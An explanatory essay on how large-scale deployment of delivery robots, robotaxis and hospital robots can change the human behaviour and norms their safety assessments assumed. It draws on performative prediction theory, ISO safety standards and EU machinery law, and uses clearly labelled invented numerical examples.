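# How deploying robots at scale changes the society they were assessed for

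## What a robot safety assessment holds fixed

Suppose a company tests a pavement delivery robot, a small wheeled machine that carries groceries or fast food to customers, on a street where hardly anyone has seen one. Passers-by slow down to look at it, the robot brakes when somebody comes close, and after some weeks without a serious collision the testers conclude that it is safe to use there. The service then succeeds, and dozens of the robots run along the same pavement every day. The robots and the pavement have not changed, but pedestrians may now behave differently. Some may step into the road to get past, and others may cut in front of a robot because they have learned that it always brakes. The testers based their conclusion on how people behaved before these changes.

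John Roberts, a Chicago resident, was impressed by the first delivery robot he saw, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Soon afterwards his family had to dodge another one, and he began to wonder what a walk would be like with "dozens of robots" on the same pavement. Starship Technologies, which makes delivery robots, replies that its machines are polite and careful and have fitted into daily life in many communities since it began in Britain in 2018. Both accounts can be true, because Starship is describing communities with the number of robots they have had so far, while Roberts is worried about a number his street does not yet have.

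### The terms

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically in them with some independence. *Make Room for Robots*, by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, uses a very similar definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A driverless car and a cart that carries linen around a hospital both count as robots in this sense. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, uses a much narrower ISO definition for industrial robots, which covers only reprogrammable manipulators, usually arms, with at least three axes of movement. Its factory totals therefore exclude driverless cars.

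A safety assessment is a judgement, before or during use, of how much harm a robot will cause under stated conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes one for its own cars. Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next* (2025) reports the company's claim that, as of October 2025, its cars had 91 percent fewer high-severity crashes than human drivers, 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 78 percent fewer in which an airbag went off. These figures cover the driving Waymo's cars had done by then, in a handful of American cities and mostly on surface streets.

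A robot is declared safe for stated conditions of use, which cover places, speeds, weather, users and tasks. Engineers who work on driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain. A company can narrow or widen them as it learns. In 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways after faults around construction zones. Its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, new software began to reach the cars on 16 June, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, according to the recall report at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

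Waymo could do this because it decides where its cars go. It has no such control over the social setting, meaning the behaviour, norms and institutions of the people a robot works among. A norm is a rule that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to, such as keeping to one side on a busy stair. An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules, such as traffic law, an apprenticeship or the division of work in a nursing home. Both shape what happens when a robot meets a person. Moe and Andrews point out in Issues in Science and Technology that right-of-way law is based on the assumption that whatever is moving along a street is a person or a machine under human control, and that it does not settle how a robot should yield to a pedestrian or make clear that it is yielding.

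An assessor who measures harm in one social setting, and keeps relying on the result as robots multiply, assumes the setting will stay the same. This fixed-setting assumption is often harmless. For example, a household with a robot vacuum cleaner is much the same whether a thousand or a million other flats have one. The assumption is less reliable where robots work among strangers, or where a profession reorganises itself around them.

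### What changes when robots multiply

Scale can alter the harm that robots do in several ways, and only one of them casts doubt on the fixed-setting assumption. The simplest runs through exposure, which means how often a situation arises in which harm could occur. As a rough rule,

expected harm = harm per encounter × number of encounters.

A robot safety assessment mainly estimates the harm per encounter. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to company figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. If the injury rate per ride had stayed constant, ten times the rides would have caused about ten times the injuries, and an assessment that gave the rate correctly would still be correct. The public may find the larger total harder to accept, but that is a disagreement about how much harm to tolerate.

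Rides are an imperfect measure of exposure. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reads the state regulator's data as showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, with nearly half of the miles driven without a passenger. Miles are a better measure of exposure for people outside the vehicle, such as cyclists, because they encounter empty cars as well as full ones.

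Machines that share software, networks or staff can also fail together. Suppose a city has a thousand cars, each of which stalls on one day in a thousand. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day, which causes little disruption. If a common cause stalls them all at once, the city can go nearly three years without a stall before all thousand cars stop in one afternoon. Each car's stall rate is the same in both cases, so testing cars individually cannot distinguish between them.

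Moe and Andrews describe such a case in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly a third of the city, and the traffic signals went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the traffic rules require, but the cars also asked remote staff to confirm their next move. So many requests arrived together that the staff could not keep up. Cars stood still in intersections and on main roads, where they got in the way of emergency crews, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for nearly an hour. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and people had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure", since neither a software flaw nor a breach of the vehicle code explained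 it. Each vehicle had behaved as cautiously as California's regulators asked, but they had designed their rules largely around the individual vehicle.

Hospital robots, like driverless cars, can fail together. The robots that carry medicines and linen between floors often run on the same Wi-Fi network as the patient records, so one network fault could stop every cart in the building. But joint failure, like greater exposure, can happen without anybody changing their habits. Even if San Francisco's drivers and pedestrians had behaved that evening exactly as they had the week before, the driverless cars would still have blocked the junctions.

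Societal feedback occurs when the spread of robots changes the social setting, and that change alters how safe or useful the robots are. In terms of the rule above, the harm per encounter shifts because encounters have become common. For example, Moe and Andrews quote a Chicago pedestrian who recalled meeting a delivery robot on the pavement and said "we instinctively got out of its way". Under draft international standards, the robot should stand aside for the person. If enough people give way to robots and come to expect it of one another, giving way becomes a norm, and this can happen before any council has discussed it.

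This could make people safer or less safe. A robot that testers rated on how well it yields would be working among people who yield to it, and it might well hit fewer of them than it did in the trial. But people who stepped off the kerb would be walking among cars, and a wheelchair user might be unable to move aside. An assessor who counted only collisions with robots would record an improvement. It is hard to tell how common any of this is in Chicago. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed Roberts's petition to suspend the robots. According to Moe and Andrews, over a quarter of them also submitted incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs. Those reports number more than a thousand, but they all come from people who want the robots paused, and they can't be converted to a rate without a count of how often pedestrians and robots meet.

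The definition excludes a Waymo software update, which changes the robot but not its setting, and a city's decision to lower a speed limit for reasons unconnected with robots. A joint failure, however, can start societal feedback. Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, have both argued that robotaxi operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. If legislators agree, fleet growth will have changed the rules the fleets operate under, and therefore the conditions for every later assessment.

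### Direct and indirect effects

A direct effect is one that a robot has on the person or thing it meets, such as running into someone's shin or blocking a pushchair. Roberts described a delivery robot that struck a person with its safety flag, which is meant to make the robot easier to see. Indirect effects reach people through how others respond to the robots. Toronto's council, for example, has kept robots off its pavements since 2021. Pedestrians may take another route, and a hospital that performs an operation by robot may stop teaching trainees to do it by hand, so that some years later it has few surgeons who could take over if the robot broke down.

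Direct effects are much easier to record than indirect ones, because they happen at a specific time and place and usually involve a machine that keeps a log. When a car hits a pedestrian who stepped into the road to avoid a robot, it is recorded as a car accident. To find indirect effects, researchers have to study people who may never have touched a robot.

Not every indirect effect is societal feedback. The Independent Workers Union of Great Britain, which represents couriers, fears that delivery robots will put its members out of work. That would be a serious social effect, but it would not affect whether the robot is safe on a pavement. It would become feedback if, for instance, so many couriers left the trade that nobody could deliver medicines on a day when the robots were not running.

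### How many robots are in use

Most robots at work in industry and public places are in factories. According to IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, 59 percent of them in China. These robots mostly work among employees, under an employer's rules.

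Robotaxis work among strangers, and their numbers are far smaller. Waymo does not publish the exact size of its fleet, so the best counts come from recalls, when it must give the regulator a number. One NHTSA recall report covers 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation, as of 20 April 2026. The company had acknowledged passing 2,000 only in the previous September (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA's June letter about the construction-zone fault, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system alone. In October the news site Semafor, relying on unnamed sources, reported a fleet of 4,000 and plans for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). In November the fleet was still around 4,000, across 15 American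 cities, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. Waymo would have to double its fleet in under two months to meet its first target, so the plans are a weak guide to how many cars will be on the road.

China has several fleets of similar size. Pony AI's quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), list 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (虎嗅网, 2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July and that Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October.

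The number of robots that one group of people meets matters more for societal feedback than the total number deployed. Bloomberg estimates, reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, put Waymo's fleet at over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. Divided by the service areas in the same list, these fleets come to very roughly three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles, one and a half in San Francisco and half a car in Phoenix. Pedestrians in Los Angeles may already live in a different social setting from those in Phoenix, even though the same company runs the cars with much the same software.

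Data on pavement delivery robots is poor. MyJoyOnline describes their use as still limited and gives only a forecast, from the research firm Transforma Insight, of 2.1 million worldwide by 2034. The industry association IFR reports in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* that almost 250,000 professional service robots, meaning robots that work for businesses outside manufacturing, were sold in 2025. About 117,500 of them were for transport and logistics, a category that combines pavement robots with machines that move goods inside buildings.

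According to the same release, about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, many of which still need a person to operate them remotely. The Bulgarian news site Taralezh reports in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* that some buyers wanted them only to collect training data for AI models, and that carmakers trying them out usually have fewer than ten. Bank of America expects deliveries of about 90,000 in 2026, according to the same article.

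Hardly any of these numbers come from a disinterested source. Waymo and Pony AI report their own fleet sizes, though both have reason to be accurate because Waymo reports to a regulator and Pony AI in a stock-exchange filing. IFR is the industry's own association, and its service-robot figures cover sales by a sample of 238 suppliers, without scaling up to the whole industry. Some robots sold in 2025 may also be unused. Still, the orders of magnitude are clear enough. Factories have millions of robots, while each driverless taxi fleet on public streets has only thousands of vehicles.

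### Where opinions divide

There are four competing positions on what follows if the setting a robot was assessed for can change. The first is that robots in large numbers alter the behaviour and institutions their assessments depended on, so a judgement that was sound at the start can become false without any fault in the machine. The second is that assessors should judge a robot against well-defined conditions, monitor it in use, and correct the machine or the rules when something goes wrong. The third is that people and institutions decide what robots become and adapt to them, and that claims that robots change society get much of the causation backwards. The fourth is that competition between companies and between countries pushes robots into use faster than anyone can reassess them, until a society depends on them too much to turn back easily.

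## The case that robots change the setting they were assessed in

The argument that robots can undermine their own safety assessments has four premises:

1. The harm a robot does depends partly on how the people around it behave, and on the norms and institutions they follow.
2. When robots become common, people change their behaviour, norms or institutions in response.
3. Some of these changes alter the harm that robots do, or the harm that people do to one another around them.
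4. Assessors go on relying on results from before the change.

It follows that an assessment can be correct at first and become wrong as robots spread, although nobody has altered the robots.

The first premise needs little evidence, at least for robots that share space with people, because a car can only hit a pedestrian who is in its path. To settle the other three, researchers have to watch how people behave around growing numbers of robots, count indirect injuries as well as direct ones, and check whether regulators and companies repeat their measurements.

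### How people adapt to robots

The Chicago pedestrian in *Issues in Science and Technology* who got out of a delivery robot's way was reacting to a single machine. Engineers who want robot cars to merge smoothly with human traffic have studied repeated encounters. A robot car can change lanes by moving into a gap and relying on the driver behind to slow down. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, point out that earlier methods for planning such manoeuvres typically treat the driver's reaction as fixed. But a driver who has let the car in several times may start to accelerate to keep it out.

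In two user studies, 11 people interacted with a drone and 20 drove a simulated car alongside a robot car. Over more than 25 interactions, the existing methods influenced people at first but then lost their effect, because participants learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A method that allowed for this adaptation stayed effective for longer. These were small studies of one person facing one robot, so they cannot show how a norm forms among many people. They are relevant to how long a trial should last, because an assessor who watches only the first few encounters records how people react to something new, and people may react differently by the twentieth.

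Pedestrians may adapt as well. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled crossing the road as a game in which people cross more boldly once they know that cars will stop. Laboratory experiments on shared driving suggest that automation can also change how people treat one another.

### Norms that robots keep alive and norms they create

Many robotics researchers have proposed teaching robots the norms of the people around them, so that a robot receptionist, for example, greets visitors as a good human receptionist would. The philosophers Coggins and Steinert (2023) object that norms change. A robot that follows today's norms can preserve a norm that people have begun to abandon, and it can also create new ones.

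Their example of a sudden change is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people in Europe stopped shaking hands within weeks. Engineers could have a robot learn from what people do, but the first people to drop a norm look just like people who are breaking it. If the robot adapts slowly, its behaviour suggests that the norm still stands, and people who would like to drop it may believe they are alone. If it adapts quickly, it may copy bad manners. Robots did not cause the pandemic, so it was not societal feedback, but feedback would begin if robots that kept offering their hands led people to keep shaking hands.

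To show how a robot could create norms, Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot nurse that respects patients' privacy, touches them only when appropriate, and speaks to them clearly and kindly. It cannot give medicine, check vital signs or handle an emergency, so patients have to remember to call a human nurse when they want more painkillers, and nurses have to learn not to leave patients alone with the robot for too long. Nobody on the ward needed these rules before the robot came. Nurses may find that reminding forgetful patients takes more time than the robot saves.

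Suppose a hospital assesses a robot's safety while its nurses make their usual rounds. The robot's record will be good, partly because a nurse is always nearby. If the hospital then buys many robots and the nurses make fewer rounds, a patient who mistakes the robot for a real nurse may wait longer for help in an emergency, even though the robot works exactly as it did in the trial. The risk could also fall if patients learn what the robot can't do and stop asking it to do those things.

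Coggins and Steinert rely on hypothetical cases and on research into other technologies, such as reports that regular users of voice assistants can pick up ways of speaking that sound rude or odd to other people. They offer no measurements from hospital wards. Their evidence makes new norms plausible, but it is not enough to support their prediction that robots will almost certainly contribute to norms that may be worse than the old ones. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) makes the related argument that because people naturally see robots as moral agents, a talking robot's words can affect human morality in ways its designers did not intend. Even where a norm does change, researchers still have to show that the change affects how many people get hurt.

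### The error in an assessment

Let R(robot, setting) stand for a robot's expected harm per encounter in a given social setting. Assessors measure

assessed harm = R(robot, setting now).

Once n robots are in use, people live with

actual harm = R(robot, setting after n robots are in use).

The error is the difference between the two:

error = R(robot, setting after n robots are in use) − R(robot, setting now).

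The robot is the same in both terms, so the assessors cannot remove the error by testing the machine more thoroughly. The error is positive if they understated the harm and negative if they overstated it. Making the fixed-setting assumption means treating the error as zero. It may actually be zero even where people have changed their habits a good deal, as long as the new habits don't affect safety.

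A change in the setting can affect R in more than one way. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on predictive models that alter what they predict, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) distinguish a change in how often situations arise from a change in what follows from them. On a street, for example, pedestrians might step into the road more often. They might also step out later and closer to the car, so even a robot that brakes quickly would hit a larger share of them.

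R leaves out indirect harm, such as injuries that human drivers cause after robots have changed people's habits. Those injuries have to be counted separately, and they can outnumber the injuries that the robots cause directly.

### A street with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Pedestrians step into the road in 2 percent of 1,000,000 encounters with cars, or 20,000 times. Human drivers hit 1 in 10,000 of the people who step out, and robots hit 1 in 50,000. If humans drive all the cars, there are 2 collisions.

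Now suppose robots replace half the cars and pedestrians behave as before. Human drivers meet 10,000 of the people who step out and hit 1 of them. Robots meet the other 10,000 and hit 0.2 on average. The total falls from 2 to 1.2, so a city that relied on the assessment would expect 40 percent fewer collisions.

But pedestrians notice that cars stop for them more often than they used to. They cannot tell the robots from the other cars, so they take more chances with all of them and now step out in 4 percent of encounters. The human drivers together meet 20,000 people who step out and hit 2 of them, while the robots together meet another 20,000 and hit 0.4. Robots are still five times less likely than human drivers to hit someone who steps out, but the total of 2.4 collisions is higher than before the robots came.

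By the formula above, the error is 0.4, because the robots' own harm has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 collisions per million encounters. But the total on the street is 1.2 collisions higher than the city expected, and human drivers account for 1 of the 1.2. Investigators who looked into these extra collisions one by one would mostly find a human driver and a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of the car, with no robot involved. A company that compared its robots with human drivers on the same street would correctly report 80 percent fewer collisions per encounter, both before and after the change.

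The table shows how far stepping out has to rise, from 2 percent, before the total is back at 2 collisions.

| Share of cars that are robots | Collisions if pedestrians behave as before | Stepping out at which the gain is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.84 | 2.2% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 3.3% |
| 75% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 100% | 0.4 | 10% |

If every driver were a robot, pedestrians would have to step out five times as often to cancel the safety gain. When a few robots share the road with many human drivers, a slight increase is enough, because the gain is small and most of the extra risk-taking happens in front of human drivers. But so few robots may not change anyone's habits.

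The result also depends on whether pedestrians can recognise a robot car. If they stepped out in 4 percent of their encounters with robots but still in 2 percent of those with human drivers, the half-robot street would have 1.4 collisions. Clearly marking robot cars would therefore limit the extra risk-taking to encounters with the cars that handle it best, though it might also encourage pedestrians to take more risks. The example leaves out how badly people are hurt and how much time pedestrians save by crossing when they like.

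### Retraining on changed behaviour

Engineers retrain many robots on records of how people have behaved around them. If the robots have changed that behaviour, the engineers are training the next version on behaviour that the last version helped to produce. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone gaming the system, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the subject as a new name for Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

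Standard machine learning treats the data as coming from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it has itself brought about:

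PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

In *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split this risk into the model's loss on the existing data and the change in loss when the data shift. These correspond to assessed harm and error, respectively. Developers can therefore lower the total in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. A robotaxi company could learn to predict pedestrians better, or it could steer them, for example by persuading the city to put railings along the kerb.

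Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep retraining, so that each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model brought about. They proved that, for a suitably well-behaved loss, the models settle down if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, which guides the training. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and so how clearly the data determine one best model. People's reactions to each new version must be weak compared with how clearly the data determine that model. Each retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time.

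When reactions to a model's predictions are too strong or too abrupt, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the model alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever, with the maximum squared error of 1 each time. If the developers stopped retraining and always predicted one half, the squared error would fall to a quarter.

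Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply the same reasoning to a robot's safety margin. An engineer measures how far other agents stray from their predicted paths, then makes the robot keep enough distance to cover, say, 95 percent of those errors. But keeping that distance changes how the robot moves and how the others respond to it, so the margin may no longer cover 95 percent of the errors. Binny and Dixit therefore recalibrate the margin repeatedly on new encounters. They prove that it settles if its sensitivity to the others' behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of that behaviour to the margin, is less than 1. In simulations with two or three moving agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent over comparable methods. Because all the agents were simulated, the experiments cannot show whether pedestrians on a real street would meet this condition.

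### Why a stable outcome need not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the data it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. Developers who reach a stable model might stop there without knowing whether another would be safer. For example, a robot car's software might predict that people will step out at a certain junction. The car crawls, people see that they can cross, and they step out. If the software had predicted that they would wait, the car would have driven through without slowing, and they would have waited. Either prediction would come true, so the engineers have no reason to change the software. They also cannot learn from their data which arrangement hurts fewer people, because they have seen only one of them.

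Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In their example, the data consist of a single value, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, which can be negative and is better when lower. Suppose β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, which satisfies the convergence condition, and the first model has θ = 1. Its loss is −0.25. On the data this model has produced, the best choice is θ = 0.75, with a loss of −0.28, so the developers switch to it. The data then shift, and the loss rises to −0.14, which is worse than before they retrained. In every later round, the new model again has a lower loss than the old one on the latest data but a higher loss once it is in use, and θ approaches 0, where the loss is the highest possible. A regulator who checked each update only against the latest data would approve all of them.

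The danger is smaller when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model and the best model can differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings L is so large that this limit rules nothing out. The "best" model is also only the one with the lowest loss by the developers' own measure. If they measure prediction errors, a car that frightens everyone off the road could score very well, because people who stay on the pavement are easy to predict.

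This theory doesn't fit robots perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues wrote about systems that predict, but robots also act. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic extend the theory to systems that choose actions. They mention that driverless cars might change how pedestrians and other cars behave until the environment is quite different from the one the cars' designers had in mind. In the basic theory, the same model also produces the same data regardless of what came before, whereas a norm depends on how people behaved in the past. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) addresses this by letting the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the system in use. The basic theory also leaves out the number of robots, which is central to the case about scale.

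The supporting experiments are mostly simulations. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated the borrowers' reactions, and Mandal and colleagues used two artificial agents on a grid. The theory shows what happens if people react strongly to each new version of a robot, but researchers still have to measure how strongly people react.

### What the argument can establish

The premises show that an assessment can mislead, but not that any particular assessment does, or in which direction. On the invented street, feedback could just as well have made people safer. Suppose the robots keep to the speed limit and the human drivers stuck behind them slow down too, so that those drivers hit 1 in 20,000 of the people who step out instead of 1 in 10,000. If pedestrians behave as before, a street with half robots has 0.7 collisions, below the 1.2 the city expected. Even if pedestrians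 step out in 4 percent of encounters, it has 1.4, still fewer than the 2 it had with human drivers alone.

Sagheb and colleagues expect that human drivers may become more aggressive around a robot car that always yields, and may drive more defensively around one that merges assertively, leaving it room. But the researchers also warn that drivers who are repeatedly cut off may eventually become more aggressive. If so, even the direction of the assessment's error could change as people gain experience.

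An assessor also cannot tell from a forecast's accuracy whether feedback has done harm. Fybish and Susnjak compare two kinds of hospital software. One predicts which patients are likely to be readmitted, so staff follow them up and some stay well, which makes the forecast look wrong even though it helped them. The other predicts which patients are likely to die, so doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. That can itself cause the death, which makes the forecast look right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A robot may therefore have changed its setting even if its results match its assessment.

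A setting can also change for reasons unrelated to robots. If pedestrians in a city full of robotaxis begin to step into traffic more often, the cause may be their phones or a badly timed crossing signal. To show that the robots caused the change, researchers would need to compare the city's streets with similar streets that have fewer robots.

Forecasting remains possible even when a forecast affects the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast makes it wrong, because people act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing that plots the outcome against the forecast in a square, with both running from 0 to 1. An unbroken line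 from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

In the same way, a safety assessor could estimate how people will behave among n robots and publish the harm expected given that behavior. But it is hard to learn how people will respond while there are few robots. This is one half of David Collingridge's dilemma about technology. The other half is that a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear.

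The easiest premise to make false is that assessors keep relying on old results. If a city counted pedestrians on the half-robot street every few months, it could see the share who step out pass 2.5 and then 3 percent, and act before the share reached 3.3 percent, where the gain disappears. The city would have to count quickly enough to keep up with the change and include the people whom human drivers hit.

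## The case for assessing against defined conditions and correcting later

Safety engineers can defend their assessment methods while accepting that robots change the settings they work in. Since nobody can test a robot against every way a society might develop, engineers can instead state the conditions under which they judge it safe, test it thoroughly under those conditions, watch it in use, and correct the machine or the rules when something goes wrong.

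On this view, a safety assessment is a conditional claim that a robot will do roughly a certain amount of harm if people behave roughly as assumed. A change in behaviour doesn't make the claim false, but nobody should keep relying on it. Suppose an engineer rates a bridge for 20-tonne lorries, and 40-tonne lorries start to use it. Her calculation is still right, and the person at fault is whoever let the heavier lorries across without asking for a new calculation.

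Waiting also has a downside. If a driverless car is safer than a human driver and a regulator holds it back until researchers can forecast its effect on pedestrians' habits, people will meanwhile have crashes that the car would have avoided. By Collingridge's reasoning, the forecast would probably be poor anyway.

This defence works only if the stated conditions include how people behave and somebody checks those conditions later. Existing standards and laws meet the first requirement better than the second.

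### A hospital cart, step by step

A hospital might use a robot cart to take clean linen from the laundry to the wards, along corridors shared with nurses, patients and visitors. The cart's designers would follow ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, and ISO 13482, whose new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. A robot arm in a factory would instead come under ISO 10218, which applies only in industrial environments, according to *Robotics* (2024) from DIN, the German standards body. These standards are voluntary, but a company that sells the cart in the European Union must also comply with EU law, including the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions.

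The designers start by defining the intended use, including what the cart is for, where it will go, how long it should last and who will be near it. They might specify corridors at least two metres wide, staff with an hour's training, and visitors with none. ISO 12100 requires them to consider the training and abilities of users, and any bystanders they can foresee, so the assessment does describe the people. But it describes the hospital at the time of design. If the hospital later halves the number of porters, ISO 12100 does not oblige the designers to find out.

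The assessment next covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Machinery Regulation defines as use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The examples in ISO 12100 include carelessness, taking the line of least resistance, and pressure to keep a machine running. A nurse in a hurry might pile boxes on the cart until they cover a sensor, or a child might jump in front of it to see it stop. This step comes closest to dealing with societal feedback. If children in the first hospitals make a game of stopping the carts, the game has become readily predictable, and the designers of the next cart must allow for it. But this doesn't help with the carts already in use unless somebody tells the manufacturer.

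The designers then list the hazards. The cart could crush someone against a wall, tip over, run over a foot or block a fire door. They have to consider each phase of the machine's life, and the principles they apply come from experience of use, incidents and accidents, according to DIN's summary of ISO 12100. If a hazard arises only when carts are common, that experience will not include it until then. The Machinery Regulation is forward-looking in one respect, because the manufacturer of a machine that learns must include hazards it can foresee from how it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. The manufacturer has no similar duty to foresee how people around the machine will change their behaviour.

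To estimate each risk, the designers combine how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Under ISO 12100 the likelihood depends on people's exposure, on the chance of a dangerous event, and on whether people can avoid the harm. As an invented example, suppose a cart meets someone at a blind corner five times a day, its sensors miss 1 person in 10,000, and 9 in 10 of the people they miss jump aside. Then

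collisions per day = 5 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/20,000,

or about one collision in 55 years. With 20 carts, the hospital should expect one about every 1,000 days, which the designers could have worked out in advance. But if staff become so used to the carts that only half of them jump aside, the hospital will have a collision about every 200 days. The fixed-setting assumption lies in the last factor, people's ability to avoid harm, which the designers estimated by watching people who were still wary of the cart.

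The designers choose protective measures in a fixed order of preference. They first try to remove the hazard, for instance by making the cart lighter and slower, then add safeguards such as bumpers and sensors, and only then turn to warnings and training. This order is sensible because a slow cart stays slow even if people ignore warnings. After each measure, the designers check whether it has created a new hazard, according to *ISO 12100:2010*, an unofficial summary. For example, nurses might switch off a loud warning beep at night. The procedure therefore requires the designers to reconsider people's reactions after they change the machine, but not after the hospital changes.

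Assessing physical contact also requires assumptions about people's bodies. The current ISO 10218 includes rules for robot arms that work beside people, which ISO previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. That document's limits on how hard an arm may press on a worker came from pain tests on 100 healthy adults. Many people in a hospital corridor are not healthy adults, which is one reason service robots need their own standard.

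The manufacturer describes any remaining risk in the instructions, and the hospital takes over managing it. This matters for the engineers' case because EU law has required employers since 1989 to adjust their safety measures as circumstances change. If nurses stop jumping aside for a robot, the hospital has to act. On a pavement, no employer owes the same duty to everyone walking there. The draft of ISO 13482 also contains no requirements for service robots in road traffic, according to iTeh's *Robotics* (2024), so a delivery robot that crosses a street needs other rules.

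Once machines are on the market, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to investigate complaints and test samples where the risks justify it, and to correct or recall machines that break the rules. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine must assess it again. But a substantial modification must be a physical or digital change to the machine, so a change in how people behave does not count, no matter how much it raises the risk.

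### How quickly the rules change

Companies can correct a robot's software quickly. Waymo's cars began returning to the freeways 17 days after the company decided on a recall over construction zones. Standards change much more slowly. ISO replaced the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 in 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report. The replacement for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was still unpublished in mid-2026.

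The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010, and the second draft of its revision failed a vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) records that a further draft was open for comment until 14 September 2026. The Italian technical site Certifico warns that the Machinery Regulation could therefore start to apply without a matching general standard, because the 2010 edition does not cover all of the regulation's requirements. Manufacturers can do more than a standard requires, but if people's habits change within two or three years, the next edition will come too late to make them do so.

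### Driverless cars

Cars fall outside the Machinery Regulation, and engineers have written separate standards for automated driving. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Engineers who follow it classify driving situations as safe or hazardous, and as known or unknown. They then try to shrink both hazardous groups, partly by searching for unknown hazards.

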